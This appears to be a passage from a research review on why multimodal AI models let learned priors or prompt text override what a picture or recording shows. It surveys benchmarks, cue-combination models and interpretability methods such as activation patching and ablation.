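Sun and colleagues conclude that the cause varies between models. They attribute GPT-5's errors to memory overriding the picture, and those of the Qwen models mainly to weak vision. In Claude Opus 4.1, they think memory and vision both influence the answer, with neither fully dominant. The explanation for GPT-5 has the most support. A ratio near 1 is harder to interpret, since it would also occur if a model tended to call slightly different shapes equal, with or without an illusion.

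A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean good vision either. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same on original and altered illusions, but it got only about half of each right. None of the 15 models averaged more than 48.4% across the two kinds, while always giving the textbook answer would score 50%. The strict scoring lowers these averages somewhat, because a model gets no credit when its two answers contradict each other.

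Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only what they could see. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy on the altered versions rose from 2% to 66%, but its accuracy on the originals fell from 98% to 14%. Sun and colleagues take the first change as evidence that GPT-5 can see the differences when it doesn't rely on memory. But the two changes together suggest that it mostly switched from answering "equal" to answering "different". Its average accuracy across both versions fell from about 50% to 40%.

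GPT-5 still got all the original controls right, so the instruction didn't make it answer "different" to everything. It may have taken the instruction as a request to describe how the illusion looks to people. If so, it was still relying on what it had learned about the illusion, and only its answer changed.

### Correct perception followed by a wrong answer

A model may also correctly answer questions about a picture's details and then give a wrong final answer. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using captions with a missing word. One caption reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but a model may write "volleyball" because that word is strongly associated with "beach".

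Fang and colleagues first asked simple questions about the picture. Is soccer being played? Are the women playing soccer, and are the men playing volleyball? They also asked about the false combinations, such as whether the women are playing volleyball. To measure the prior, they had each model complete the caption without the picture and compared the probability of its answer, *a*, with that of the correct word, *c*:

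$$\text{prior score}=\frac{P(a\mid\text{caption})}{P(a\mid\text{caption})+P(c\mid\text{caption})}$$

A prior score of 0.99 means the caption alone favours the model's answer over the correct one by 99 to 1. Fang and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, then looked only at captions for which a model had answered all the simple questions correctly. For these captions, accuracy on the missing word was 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower when the prior score was at least 0.99 than when it was below 0.99.

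All five models showed this pattern, but some of the groups were small. The largest drop, from 97.7% to 89.9%, came from comparing 43 captions with 99. Even with the strongest priors, the models completed about 90% or more of the captions correctly, so they seldom chose the wrong word after perceiving everything correctly.

Many of the wrong completions came with mistakes about the picture. When a model kept its wrong text-only answer after receiving the picture, it rejected the false combinations only 16 to 30% of the time, compared with 53 to 61% when the picture led it to correct its answer. The prior could have affected those simple questions too, since women playing volleyball on a beach is a plausible scene. If so, the drop of 2 to 8 percentage points would capture only the part of the prior's effect that appears at the last step.

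The simple questions may also have made the task easier. "Are the women playing soccer?" includes the correct word, whereas the model has to supply that word to fill in the caption. A model could answer the question correctly even if it hadn't detected the soccer game when it filled in the caption.

Fang and colleagues therefore rewrote captions to weaken the prior without changing which details the captions mentioned. One caption described a mushroom that a woman is "holding up to" a girl, and they changed the phrase to "holding in front of." These edits sometimes changed a model's answer, even though its answers to the simple questions stayed the same. They selected these examples to show that this can happen, so the examples don't indicate how often it does. The new wording could also have changed the answer for a reason other than the weaker prior.

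### Words supplied over silence

Speech transcription can go wrong in a similar way. OpenAI's Whisper writes a transcript token by token, using both the recording and the words it has already written. During a pause, the recording provides little evidence for any particular word, but the model may still write a fluent sentence.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in 2023 tests, about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. About 38% of these inventions were potentially harmful, for example because they added violence or made false claims about people. Invented text was more common for speakers who paused for longer, including people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

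When a transcription system writes a sentence for a silent recording, the error differs from the four-legged answer because there are no spoken words for the sentence to contradict. A prior favoring speech is reasonable in such a system, and a familiar phrase may be the best guess when a word is muffled. The system relies too heavily on that prior when it writes a sentence although nothing in the recording suggests that anyone is speaking.

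## What decides whether the prior or the input wins?

Models in the ClashEval test rarely kept a wrong answer when a document corrected it, but models shown the altered pictures in VLMBias gave the default answer about three-quarters of the time. Results differ just as sharply among studies where a text passage conflicts with a picture, and those studies provide more of an explanation for the difference.

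*Words or Vision* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports "blind faith in text" in vision-language models, a tendency to follow a passage over a picture when the two conflict. Deng and colleagues gave ten models a picture, a question about it and a passage supporting a wrong answer, and warned in the prompt that the passage might contain errors. They compared each reply with the model's answers from the passage alone and from the picture alone. Among replies about everyday photographs that matched one of the two, 86% of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's and 83% of Claude Haiku's matched the passage-only answer.

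Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Text-Dominance*, found nearly the opposite. They tested ten models that accept text, images and sound, using examples that combined a sentence, a picture and a recording, each about a different subject. When asked what the example was mainly about, eight of the ten models chose the picture's subject more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 72% of cases and the sentence's subject in 7%.

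Even within *Words or Vision*, a fixed preference for text or pictures can't explain the results. GPT-4o sided with the wrong text on 49% of maths problems, 27% of photographs and only 1% of web pages, where the task was to name the brand. When Deng and colleagues grouped questions by how certain a model was with each source alone, the model tended to follow the source it was more certain with. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) likewise reports that a model follows a source less often the more uncertain it is about that source relative to the other. The level of relative uncertainty at which it follows both equally often shows whether it also has a preference apart from this effect.

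### Sight and touch

*Effects of Haptic Information on the Perception of Dynamic 3-D Movement* describes a similar dispute psychologists once had about whether people rely more on vision or touch. Rock and Victor used a lens to distort how large an object looked, and people trusted their eyes over their hands. Other experiments found that touch could override vision when vision was less reliable.

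In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked people to judge an object's width by sight and touch while they added visual noise. As *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction* describes, people relied less on sight and more on touch as the noise increased. The best way to combine two such estimates, according to *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

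$$w_{\text{sight}}=\frac{1/\sigma^2_{\text{sight}}}{1/\sigma^2_{\text{sight}}+1/\sigma^2_{\text{touch}}}$$

Here σ is the typical size of the error. If it is 1 mm for sight and 2 mm for touch, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and touch 0.2. An object that looks 50 mm wide and feels 55 mm wide should then seem about 51 mm wide. If blur raises the error of sight to 4 mm, the weights swap, so touch dominates and the estimate becomes 54 mm.

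### A rule for text and pictures

Barua and colleagues adapted this idea to questions with two candidate answers. In one example, a passage describes an overcast, grey sky and the picture shows a blue one. As with the five-legged dog, the log-odds of the two answers equal the evidence plus the prior, but here the evidence comes from both the passage and the picture. If the two are independent once the answer is fixed, the total evidence is the sum of the text evidence and the image evidence.

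Researchers can't observe the text evidence or the picture evidence directly, but they can calculate both. When a model is given only the passage, its log-odds equal the text evidence plus the prior, so subtracting the prior leaves the text evidence. Subtracting the prior from the log-odds with only the picture leaves the picture evidence.

An ideal observer would add the three terms as they are. With a weight on each kind of evidence to allow for bias, the rule becomes:

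$$S=w_T E_T+w_I E_I+\pi$$

*S* is the log-odds with both sources present, *E* is the evidence from text or image, *w* is its weight, and π is the prior. Positive values favour the passage's answer, and negative values favour the picture's. The evidence varies by question, but the weights are fixed for a given model and type of question.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text evidence is +5 with a weight of 0.8, the image evidence is −3 with a weight of 1.1, and the prior is 0. The total is 4 − 3.3 = +0.7. Read as the natural logarithm of the odds, this gives odds of about 2 to 1, so the text wins with a probability of about 67% even though the picture has the larger weight. If a sharper picture strengthened the image evidence to −4, the total would be −0.4 and the picture would win with a probability of about 60%. Changing only the prior to −1 in the original case would also favor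 the picture, with a probability of about 57%.

### Testing the rule

Barua and colleagues tested four small open models on 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred the pictures by varying amounts and separately replaced 0 to 100% of the words in the passages with random ones. The models shifted towards the passage's answer when the picture was blurred and towards the picture's answer when words were replaced. The shift was usually gradual, but on documents slight blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the picture to the passage, probably because the model could no longer read the print.

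The researchers fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was degraded, then used them to predict the models' log-odds on new questions with both sources degraded. The table compares the weighted sum with four rival rules by R², the share of the variation that a rule accounts for, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma 3 4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
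| Follow only the source the model is surer of | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add both sources, each with a weight of 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum in which the sources can interact | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weighted sum with a free weight for the prior and an added constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

The weighted sum did much better than the rule of following the more certain source, so these models seem to draw on both sources. Letting the effect of the passage depend on the picture barely improved the weighted sum, which supports the assumption that the two effects add. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, compared similar rules for people judging the size of a disk held between finger and thumb, and also favoured the view that people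 combine the cues.

The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the pictures and reworded passages to give vaguer support, for example by replacing the mention of a clearly visible ski brand with one of some European manufacturer. The old weights predicted the results about as well as newly fitted ones, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

All of these figures come from the probabilities of two fixed answers, which don't always match the written reply that users see. When the models could reason before choosing between the two answers, their choice agreed with the log-odds in 75 to 82% of cases, excluding those where the choice depended on the order of the options.

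Models that appear to blend two sources of information may sometimes be switching between them from one answer to the next. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six models for the position of a marker on a ruler. Each model received a picture of the marker, blurred to varying degrees, and a sentence that gave a range for its position. All six gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but their adjustments were only 11 to 82% as large as an ideal observer's. Between 39 and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 for the picture could therefore mean that a model used the text for most answers and the picture for the rest.

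*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) found that strong models can combine cues from different sources efficiently, but that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this skill.

### Why the text so often wins

Barua and colleagues found that, on undamaged inputs, the text evidence was on average 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence. This held for every model and question type. It is unsurprising because a model has to interpret a picture to get an answer that a passage states directly.

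The weights often favoured pictures. Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash gave text only about 56 to 68% as much weight as pictures. On real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B's text evidence averaged 4.8 with a weight of 0.48, and its picture evidence averaged 1.7 with a weight of 0.71. Multiplying evidence by weight gives about 2.3 for text and 1.2 for pictures, so the model leaned towards the text despite giving pictures more weight. On documents, where pictures supplied stronger evidence, the two products were nearly equal and the model leaned slightly towards the picture.

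Much of the "blind faith in text" could come from this difference in strength. Barua and colleagues reused many of the passages from *Words or Vision* but tested different models, so they haven't shown that the explanation holds for the original results. The explanation is even harder to apply to *Beyond Text-Dominance*. Its sentences were as plain as "the bird is squawking", so weak text is an unlikely reason for the preference for pictures. The question may have contributed, since someone asked what an example is mainly about might reasonably describe the picture.

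One result from Deng and colleagues does point to a real bias. The open model Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the picture than after it. The order adds no information about which source is right, so it should not affect an observer who weighs the evidence correctly.

### From two inputs to a learned prior

A passage that contradicts a picture is part of the input, unlike the expectation that dogs have four legs, which comes from training. Barua and colleagues measured the learned prior for each question but did not vary it, and on average it favoured neither answer by much. They list this as a limitation.

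The researchers' most flexible rule gives some indication of how much the prior counted. The prior's weight was close to 1 for three of the models, as Bayes' rule requires, and between 0.53 and 0.66 for Qwen3.5-4B, which relied on its prior less than Bayes' rule requires. Most of the weights on the evidence were below 1. If those estimates are accurate, the other three models gave the prior too much weight relative to the evidence, which is prior-driven bias by definition. However, random errors in measuring the evidence also lower its estimated weights. When the researchers averaged over many questions before fitting, these weights rose, in several cases to about 1.

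The rule alone can't explain the five-legged dog. When a picture is the only source, its evidence is defined as the difference between the model's log-odds with and without it, so the prior and the evidence always add up to the model's final log-odds. Evidence is also measured by a source's effect on the model, which may be much smaller than its effect on a person. If the fifth leg barely changes the model's answer, the picture counts as weak evidence, whether the model failed to detect the leg or detected it and gave it little weight.

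A proper test has to vary the clarity of the image and compare priors of different strengths. Vankadaru and DuTell did this and found that the effects of image clarity and prior strength add in log-odds, but together explain only 3 to 10% of the variation in whether the model's answer follows the prior or the image.

Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, for example making a banana purple. They asked models for the colour of either "the banana" or "the object" in a marked box. The picture was the same, but the word "banana" should strengthen the expectation of yellow. On clear pictures, naming objects that have a usual colour lowered the probability the models gave to the colour shown by 4 to 9 percentage points. Naming objects without a usual colour had no such effect. As the researchers drained the colour from the pictures, the name had a larger relative effect in five of the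 six models. Bayes' rule predicts this direction, but Xie and Alanwar's predictions of the effect's size, based on each model's own prior and evidence, failed their checks.

### Expectations planted by the prompt

A prompt can create an expectation that the model never learned in training. In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied such expectations and the visual evidence separately. They generated 124 scenes, each with one object that looked out of place, and edited out another object that people would expect to see there. They then asked whether each object was present, for a total of 1,240 test items.

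Some prompts contained only the question. In others, the user first said they suspected, believed or were certain of something misleading, such as that the out-of-place object was not in the image. To strengthen the visual evidence, the researchers cropped some images to the object and its immediate surroundings, or to the object alone.

Many open models denied more of the objects in the picture as the user's statement became more confident. Cropping the pictures reduced these denials in most models. Wang and colleagues scored each model out of 100 on recognising objects in the cropped pictures without a misleading statement, and separately on answering correctly across all four levels of pressure on the full pictures.

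| Model | Cropped pictures, no statement | Full pictures, all four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 89 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88 | 85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 91 |

InstructBLIP-7B recognised about as many cropped objects as Claude Opus 4.6 but did far worse on the test that added misleading statements to some prompts, so good perception doesn't make a model resistant to misleading text. However, the gap between its two scores exaggerates the effect of the statements, because the second score includes errors on prompts with no statement. The first score also covers only objects that were present, so a model that tends to answer "yes" will do well on it.

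Wang and colleagues tested four InternVL2.5 models on every combination of statement and view. Cropping lowered the error rate at each level of certainty, by roughly similar amounts in most of the models. They conclude that the effects of certainty and cropping are approximately separable. This only loosely resembles the weighted sum, because equal changes in percentage points are not equal changes in log-odds. A rise from 10% to 20% is twice as large in log-odds as a rise from 50% to 60%.

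The user's statements, which Wang and colleagues call "priors", are better treated as evidence in Bayes' rule. A user who claims to be certain that an object is missing may well be right, and the claim should count for more if the object is small or half hidden, and for very little if it fills the picture. If a model still accepts the claim when the object fills the picture, its behavior is closer to sycophancy than to the effect of a prior from training.

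### Describing flowers that aren't there

The same distinction applies to the experiment in which Rudman and colleagues asked models to describe four waterlilies in a picture of three. They first asked three open models of about 7 billion parameters to count the objects in each picture. For each model, they kept only the pictures it counted correctly, then asked it to describe one to five more objects than the picture showed.

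With two to four objects in the picture, the models usually gave the true number, but they accepted the false one in about 20 to 40% of cases, mostly when it was only one too high. With more than four, they accepted it far more often, in up to 80 to 90% of cases, regardless of how exaggerated it was; one model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine.

Rudman and colleagues suggest that the models were less sure of larger counts. When asked only how many objects there were, the models gave the right number a high probability for counts up to four and a lower one for five or more. This fits the idea that models rely more on the text when the visual evidence is weaker. A model's confidence correlated moderately with its response to the false number in two models (0.37 and 0.46) but only weakly in the third (0.1).

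Low confidence can't be the whole explanation. A model that is unsure whether a picture shows nine cats or ten should still reject fifty-nine. The wording probably contributed, because a request to describe the fifty-nine cats presupposes that there are fifty-nine. The models may have treated the number as part of the instruction rather than as a claim to check.

The researchers also ran a version with colours, where a prompt might ask for a description of a purple banana when the picture shows a yellow one. The learned prior and the picture both support yellow, and only the prompt supports purple. Across the colour test, the models repeated the prompt's false colour in 80 to 99% of cases. Xie and Alanwar tested the reverse, with a purple banana in the picture and only the word "banana" to suggest yellow. Most answers still gave the colour shown. The models and tasks differ, so the percentages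 aren't directly comparable, but a false colour stated in the prompt seems to mislead these models much more than one they merely associate with the object.

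## Where inside the network is the input overruled?

A model that calls a purple banana yellow may have failed to register the colour, or it may have registered the colour and answered "yellow" anyway. Both failures produce the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. The classifier test by Vo and colleagues suggests that information about the fifth leg usually reaches the image encoder's output. It is harder to find out what the rest of the network does with that information.

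### Swapping and removing activations

In activation patching, researchers copy activations (the numbers a network computes for each token at each layer) from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model is shown a blue banana, asked its colour, and correctly answers "blue". The researchers run the model again on a yellow banana and save the activations. They then repeat the first run, but replace the activations at the image positions in layer 10 with the saved ones. If the answer changes to "yellow", the model was still getting the colour from the image positions at layer 10. If the same swap at layer 25 makes no difference, attention heads have probably already copied the colour to the position where the model writes its answer.

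Ablation removes a part of the network. Researchers set the output of one attention head to zero, or to its average over many inputs, so that the output carries no information about the picture being tested. If the model's answer changes from "blue" to "yellow", the model needed that head to answer "blue". If the answer stays the same, the head may still matter, because other heads can carry the same information.

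A simpler method, the logit lens, leaves the run unchanged. It applies the network's final step, which turns activations into word probabilities, to the activations of an earlier layer. The result is a rough guide to the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

### An eagle in place of a parrot

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2025) pairs 500 pictures of strange scenes with unfinished sentences whose usual ending contradicts the picture. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence is "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, the open model LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" fell to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%.

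Vankadaru and DuTell used these items for most of their experiments on eleven open models with eight different designs. In the pirate item, the picture supports "eagle" and the prior supports "parrot". For each model, they kept only the items on which it chose the prior's answer without the picture, about 400 per model. When given the picture, the models chose the answer it supported in 64 to 82% of cases, far better than the 17% accuracy of the models in the main VLMBias test. A whole eagle is probably easier to make out than one extra leg, and the models only had to favour one of two given answers.

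Vankadaru and DuTell tracked the model's choice through the network using the margin, the log-odds of the picture's answer against the prior's. A positive margin means the model favours the picture's answer, which here is the eagle. In LLaVA-NeXT, turning the eagle grey was enough to make the margin negative.

They also blurred the pictures or added noise in steps, and measured the prior for each item as the log-odds of the prior's answer without the picture. They then fitted this rule:

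$$\log\frac{P(\text{image wins})}{P(\text{prior wins})}=a\log\tau-b\,\pi+c$$

Here τ is the clarity of the picture, calculated from the amount of blur or noise, and π is the strength of the prior. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* differ between models. In ten of the eleven models, both *a* and *b* were reliably above zero, so a clearer picture and a weaker prior each made the model more likely to answer from the picture. In Gemma 3, only the effect of clarity was reliable. A typical value of *b* was about 0.2, so raising the prior's log-odds by 1 lowers the odds of an answer based on the picture by about 18%.

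The effects of blur and of the prior's strength seem to be independent. In seven tests where the researchers matched the blur to the size at which the model processes pictures, the strongest blur lowered the picture's win rate over the prior by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak, medium or strong. The size matters because some models shrink pictures first, which removes most of the blur. In three models, clarity seemed to have almost no effect until the researchers blurred the pictures after shrinking them.

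The prior's effect is also causal, at least in the three LLaVA models where Vankadaru and DuTell tested this. When they added words before the sentence to strengthen or weaken the prior, the models' choices shifted in the expected direction.

### Why the rule predicts so little

Clarity and prior strength together explain only 3 to 10% of the deviance, a measure of how far predictions are from outcomes, on items left out of the fitting. The weighted sum that Barua and colleagues fitted to conflicts between text and pictures explained 69 to 86% of the variation.

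Most of this gap probably comes from how each team measured the picture's evidence. Barua and colleagues measured how strongly each picture influenced the model when the picture was the only source, whereas τ is the same for every picture with the same blur. Equally blurred pictures of a large eagle against a plain sky and a small eagle half hidden by a hat get the same τ, although a model will recognise the large eagle far more easily.

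The teams also predicted different things. Barua and colleagues predicted log-odds, where a near miss still counts as a good prediction. Vankadaru and DuTell predicted wins and losses, and even an accurate 70% chance leaves much of a win or loss unexplained. The low figure is therefore compatible with the idea that models add up evidence, but it means that blur and prior strength poorly predict which pictures a model will overrule. Measuring the model's response to each picture gives better predictions but does not explain why some clear pictures have so little effect.

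### The object that contradicts the prior

Blurring the eagle affects the answer much more than blurring the scene around it. In ten of the eleven models, blurring, adding noise or removing colour lowered the margin more when applied only to the object that contradicts the prior than when applied to the rest of the picture. Blurring only the object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91, which divides the odds of the answer the picture supports by roughly 2 to 7. Turning an equal area elsewhere in the picture grey lowered the margin by at most 0.13.

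Vankadaru and DuTell also tested three commercial models whose activations they couldn't examine, using the developers' services: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Clearer pictures made all three more likely to give the picture's answer. When the researchers cropped the picture to the object, the models kept the picture's answer 83 to 91% of the time, compared with 30 to 51% for a random crop of the same size.

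Sharpening an already clear object or raising its contrast didn't make models follow the picture more often in any of the nine models Vankadaru and DuTell tested, although they had predicted it would. Enlarging the object by half didn't help either. Cropping to the object made eight of nine open models follow the picture less often, by as much as 13 percentage points.

The cropping result seems to conflict with VLMBias, where removing the background more than doubled accuracy. A likely reason is that the prior came from different sources. In VLMBias the model could recognize a dog from the rest of the animal, so cropping to the legs weakened the prior. In the pirate item the sentence itself suggests the parrot, so cropping removes useful context without weakening the prior.

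On heavily blurred pictures, restoring only the object raised the win rate by 10 to 35 percentage points, while restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little. So the object's clarity seems to matter only until the model can recognise it, and the errors that remain after that have another cause.

The object may not play the same special role in ordinary photographs. On yes/no questions about such photographs, turning the object grey affected three LLaVA models about as much as turning everything else grey. The prior for these questions was mostly a general tendency to answer yes or no, with little connection to the object.

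### From the picture to the answer

To find where the network carries the evidence from a picture, Vankadaru and DuTell made a grey copy of each one. The grey copy lowers the margin because it lacks some of the evidence. They then patched activations from the run on the grey copy into the run on the original, one group of layers at a time. If a patch lowers the margin as much as the grey copy does, it has replaced the activations that carried the missing evidence. The table shows how much of the drop each patch reproduced in LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers.

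| Layers patched | At the image positions | At the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4–7 | 100% | 0% |
| 8–11 | 98% | 2% |
| 12–15 | 95% | 12% |
| 16–19 | 77% | 37% |
| 20–23 | 28% | 65% |
| 24–27 | 7% | 86% |
| 28–31 | 3% | 88% |

The picture enters at one end of the network and the answer leaves at the other, so the evidence has to move at some point. In all eleven models, the two columns crossed between 53% and 74% of the way through the network. The route varied more than the depth. In Fuyu, almost none of the evidence passed through the words of the question, while in Gemma 3 more than half did.

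The crossing came at nearly the same depth when the picture agreed with the prior. Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that prior override happens on the model's ordinary route for reading pictures, not on a special route for conflicts. After filtering, only 19 to 43 agreeing pictures remained for this comparison in each LLaVA model.

### Removing the picture's influence and restoring it

Attention heads bring the evidence to the answer position. Ortu and colleagues ranked the heads of two models by how strongly each one pushed towards the picture's answer. In LLaVA-NeXT, the top 20 heads directed 61% of their attention to the picture, compared with an average of 22% for all heads. Each layer also has a feed-forward block, which processes every position separately. These blocks more often pushed towards the usual answer.

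Vankadaru and DuTell used half of the items to pick 20 heads in each model that carry the picture's answer, then ablated them on the other half. In every design except Gemma 3's, this reversed 4 to 25% of the choices that had matched the picture. Ablating random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. They then amplified the chosen heads in nine models, tripling each head's deviation from its average output. Only 12 to 33% of the choices that had matched the prior switched to the picture's answer. On a second set of pictures, amplifying these heads worked better than amplifying random ones in only five of the nine models.

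Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that the picture's influence is much easier to remove than to restore. The strongest evidence comes from their edits to the pictures. Blurring the object removed many of the picture's wins, but no edit to a clean picture raised its win rate. Replacing the picture with a blank grey one removed 90 to 99% of its wins in the three LLaVA models, and none of their interventions worked nearly as well at restoring the picture's influence.

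The experiments on heads are weaker support, because amplifying the heads reversed a larger share of choices than ablating them did. In another test, the researchers removed the 256 directions in which the activations at the image positions varied most. In the LLaVA models, this reversed 34 to 42% of the choices that had followed the picture and only 3 to 5% of those that had followed the prior. We would expect this difference anyway, since removing visual information will rarely correct a wrong "parrot" to "eagle".

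The broad pattern is also better supported than the details. Vankadaru and DuTell specified 19 tests in advance. Two succeeded in every model, seven failed, seven gave mixed results across models, and the researchers couldn't complete the other three.

### The right letters and the wrong word

Text-only models can also do the necessary work and then give a more familiar answer. In one example from *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Llama 3 8B decoded a cipher one letter at a time, correctly wrote the letters of "infidel", then gave the word as "infield". When the same model counted the letters in a row, it did well if the row's length was a multiple of ten but got most other lengths wrong every time.

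The researchers measured the prior by asking the model to guess the decoded word before it received the coded one. They used the logit lens to compare this prior with the answers each layer favoured for the real questions. Most layers matched the prior on either nearly all the questions or almost none, so its influence seems concentrated in particular layers.

They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recover the correct answers from the activations. The probe did well when its training and test questions shared the same answers, but its accuracy fell to about 0% on answers that were not in its training data. It had mostly memorised answers, so its success was not evidence of what the model had computed.

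Prompting and fine-tuning gave better evidence. Adding the instruction "do not rely on your prior knowledge" raised accuracy from 12% to 49% on counting and from 13% to 46% on acronyms, but only from 32% to 35% on the cipher. The instruction contains no information about the answers, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the items it got wrong without it.

The researchers also fine-tuned a single layer on a few thousand examples and tested the model on answers that did not appear in those examples. Accuracy rose to 72% on counting and to over 99% on the other two tasks. The errors also stopped following the prior. Counting accuracy no longer peaked at multiples of ten but fell as the rows got longer, as we would expect if the remaining errors came from the difficulty of counting.

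Fine-tuning may have taught the model some of the skill, since the model saw each example 50 times. To check this, the researchers fine-tuned it on two tasks where the prior should matter little, including three-digit multiplication. Performance on these tasks improved much less, so fine-tuning probably helped mainly by reducing the prior's influence.

### Reporting the picture when asked about the world

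Models also make the opposite error, following the picture when the question asks for prior knowledge. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave five open models pictures of recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour each object usually is. The correct answer for the strawberry is still red. The models answered 92 to 96% of questions correctly with normal pictures but only 18 to 56% with recoloured ones, mostly because they gave the colour in the picture.

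To find where the choice forms, Lietzow and colleagues patched activations between two runs on the same picture. They asked for the colour of the strawberry "here" in one run and for its usual colour in the other. The patches had most of their effect in a range of layers that began 52 to 76% of the way through the network. Between 2.5 and 4.8% of all attention heads stood out, most of them in the second half of the network. Ablating the heads that supported the choice changed 68 to 96% of the answers that had correctly given the usual colour, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of those that had correctly given the visible colour.

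Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models answer from the picture by default and need a small set of heads to answer from general knowledge instead. This is hard to reconcile with models reporting four legs when a picture shows five, but they analysed only the pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly. They therefore excluded every case where the model was asked about the picture and gave the usual colour. The words "here" and "usually" may also explain part of the result, since the heads could be responding to the instruction more than to the conflict between the picture and general knowledge.

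Lietzow and colleagues partly checked this by keeping the question the same and changing the picture. Ablating the heads they found this way changed 2 to 41% of the visible-colour answers, so in some models answers based on the picture also depend on particular heads.

Ablation had opposite effects in the two experiments because the researchers chose different heads. Vankadaru and DuTell ablated heads that push towards the picture's answer, so more answers followed the prior. Lietzow and colleagues ablated heads that let the model answer from general knowledge, so more answers followed the picture. It remains unclear whether those general-knowledge heads also cause the mistake when someone asks how many legs the dog in the picture has.

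### When the sound doesn't fit the video

Seeing an object in a video can lead a model to expect a particular sound from it. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a video that shows a car and a woman walking a dog, all silent, while an ambulance siren sounds off screen. A model asked to describe the scene reports an engine and barking but omits the siren.

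They tested this by swapping the soundtracks of real videos. Qwen2.5-Omni 3B's descriptions scored 60% for accuracy about the sound with the original soundtrack, and 23% with one from another video. Yet when the researchers applied the logit lens to the audio positions, they found words for many of the sounds missing from the descriptions, and the decoded words scored 61%. The comparison somewhat favors the activations, because a sound counted if a suitable word appeared anywhere among the decoded ones, whereas a description has to mention it.

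Selvakumar and colleagues then prevented the model from attending to the video as it generated words. When they did this in the deeper layers, the model described mismatched soundtracks more accurately. This is good evidence that visual information was crowding out audio information that the model had already processed.

In *Compositional Failure in Audio-Visual LLMs*, Sudheer, Li and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with weaker evidence. They asked VideoLLaMA 2 whether the sound and video matched, for example when a barking dog appeared with engine noise. Using the logit lens, they found that the model's preferred answer stopped changing around layer 25 or 26, near the end of the network. They also found 21 heads in layers 15 to 18 whose removal increased errors. *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs*, which reports the same experiments, concludes that the model detects the conflict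 early and later overwrites it.

Sudheer and colleagues call this link correlational, and their evidence for the heads is weak. They used 100 examples and counted a head if removing it raised the error rate by at least one percentage point, so one more wrong answer was enough.

The prior in this experiment is also mainly a tendency to favour either "yes" or "no". Three versions of the model with different training all scored about 50%, but from the first version to the last, accuracy fell from 56% to 35% on questions where the answer was "yes" and rose from 44% to 65% where it was "no". Training had changed which answer the model favoured without making it better at comparing sound and video. Another model, InternVideo2, scored 60% overall but only 28% on conflict items. The correct answer was "no" for 92% of those items, so a tendency to answer "yes" could explain much of the drop.

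### What decoding can prove

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) argue that vision-language models usually encode an unusual visual detail but fail to use it in their answers. They showed ten models pictures of things such as a blue banana and trained probes to read the colour from the activations. The probes already did well a tenth of the way through the network, with an AUROC above 0.86. Their accuracy was about the same whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow".

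This makes it unlikely that the colour failed to reach the language model, but a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues therefore used patching. While a model processed the picture of the blue banana, they replaced its activations at every position with those from a picture of a yellow one, and 60 to 84% of the answers changed from the visible colour to the usual colour. Replacing only the image positions had nearly the same effect in most models. However, a picture of a yellow banana also supports the answer "yellow", so the experiment shows that the models were using the picture but not how a prior overrules it.

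Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) show in *Decodable Is Not Grounded* how misleading a probe can be. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object in a picture was relative to another. When the answer was "above" or "below", a probe could recover it from the activations 94% of the time, but the model itself was right only 59% of the time. When the researchers replaced the picture with a blank, the model was right 60% of the time, so its answers didn't depend on the picture.

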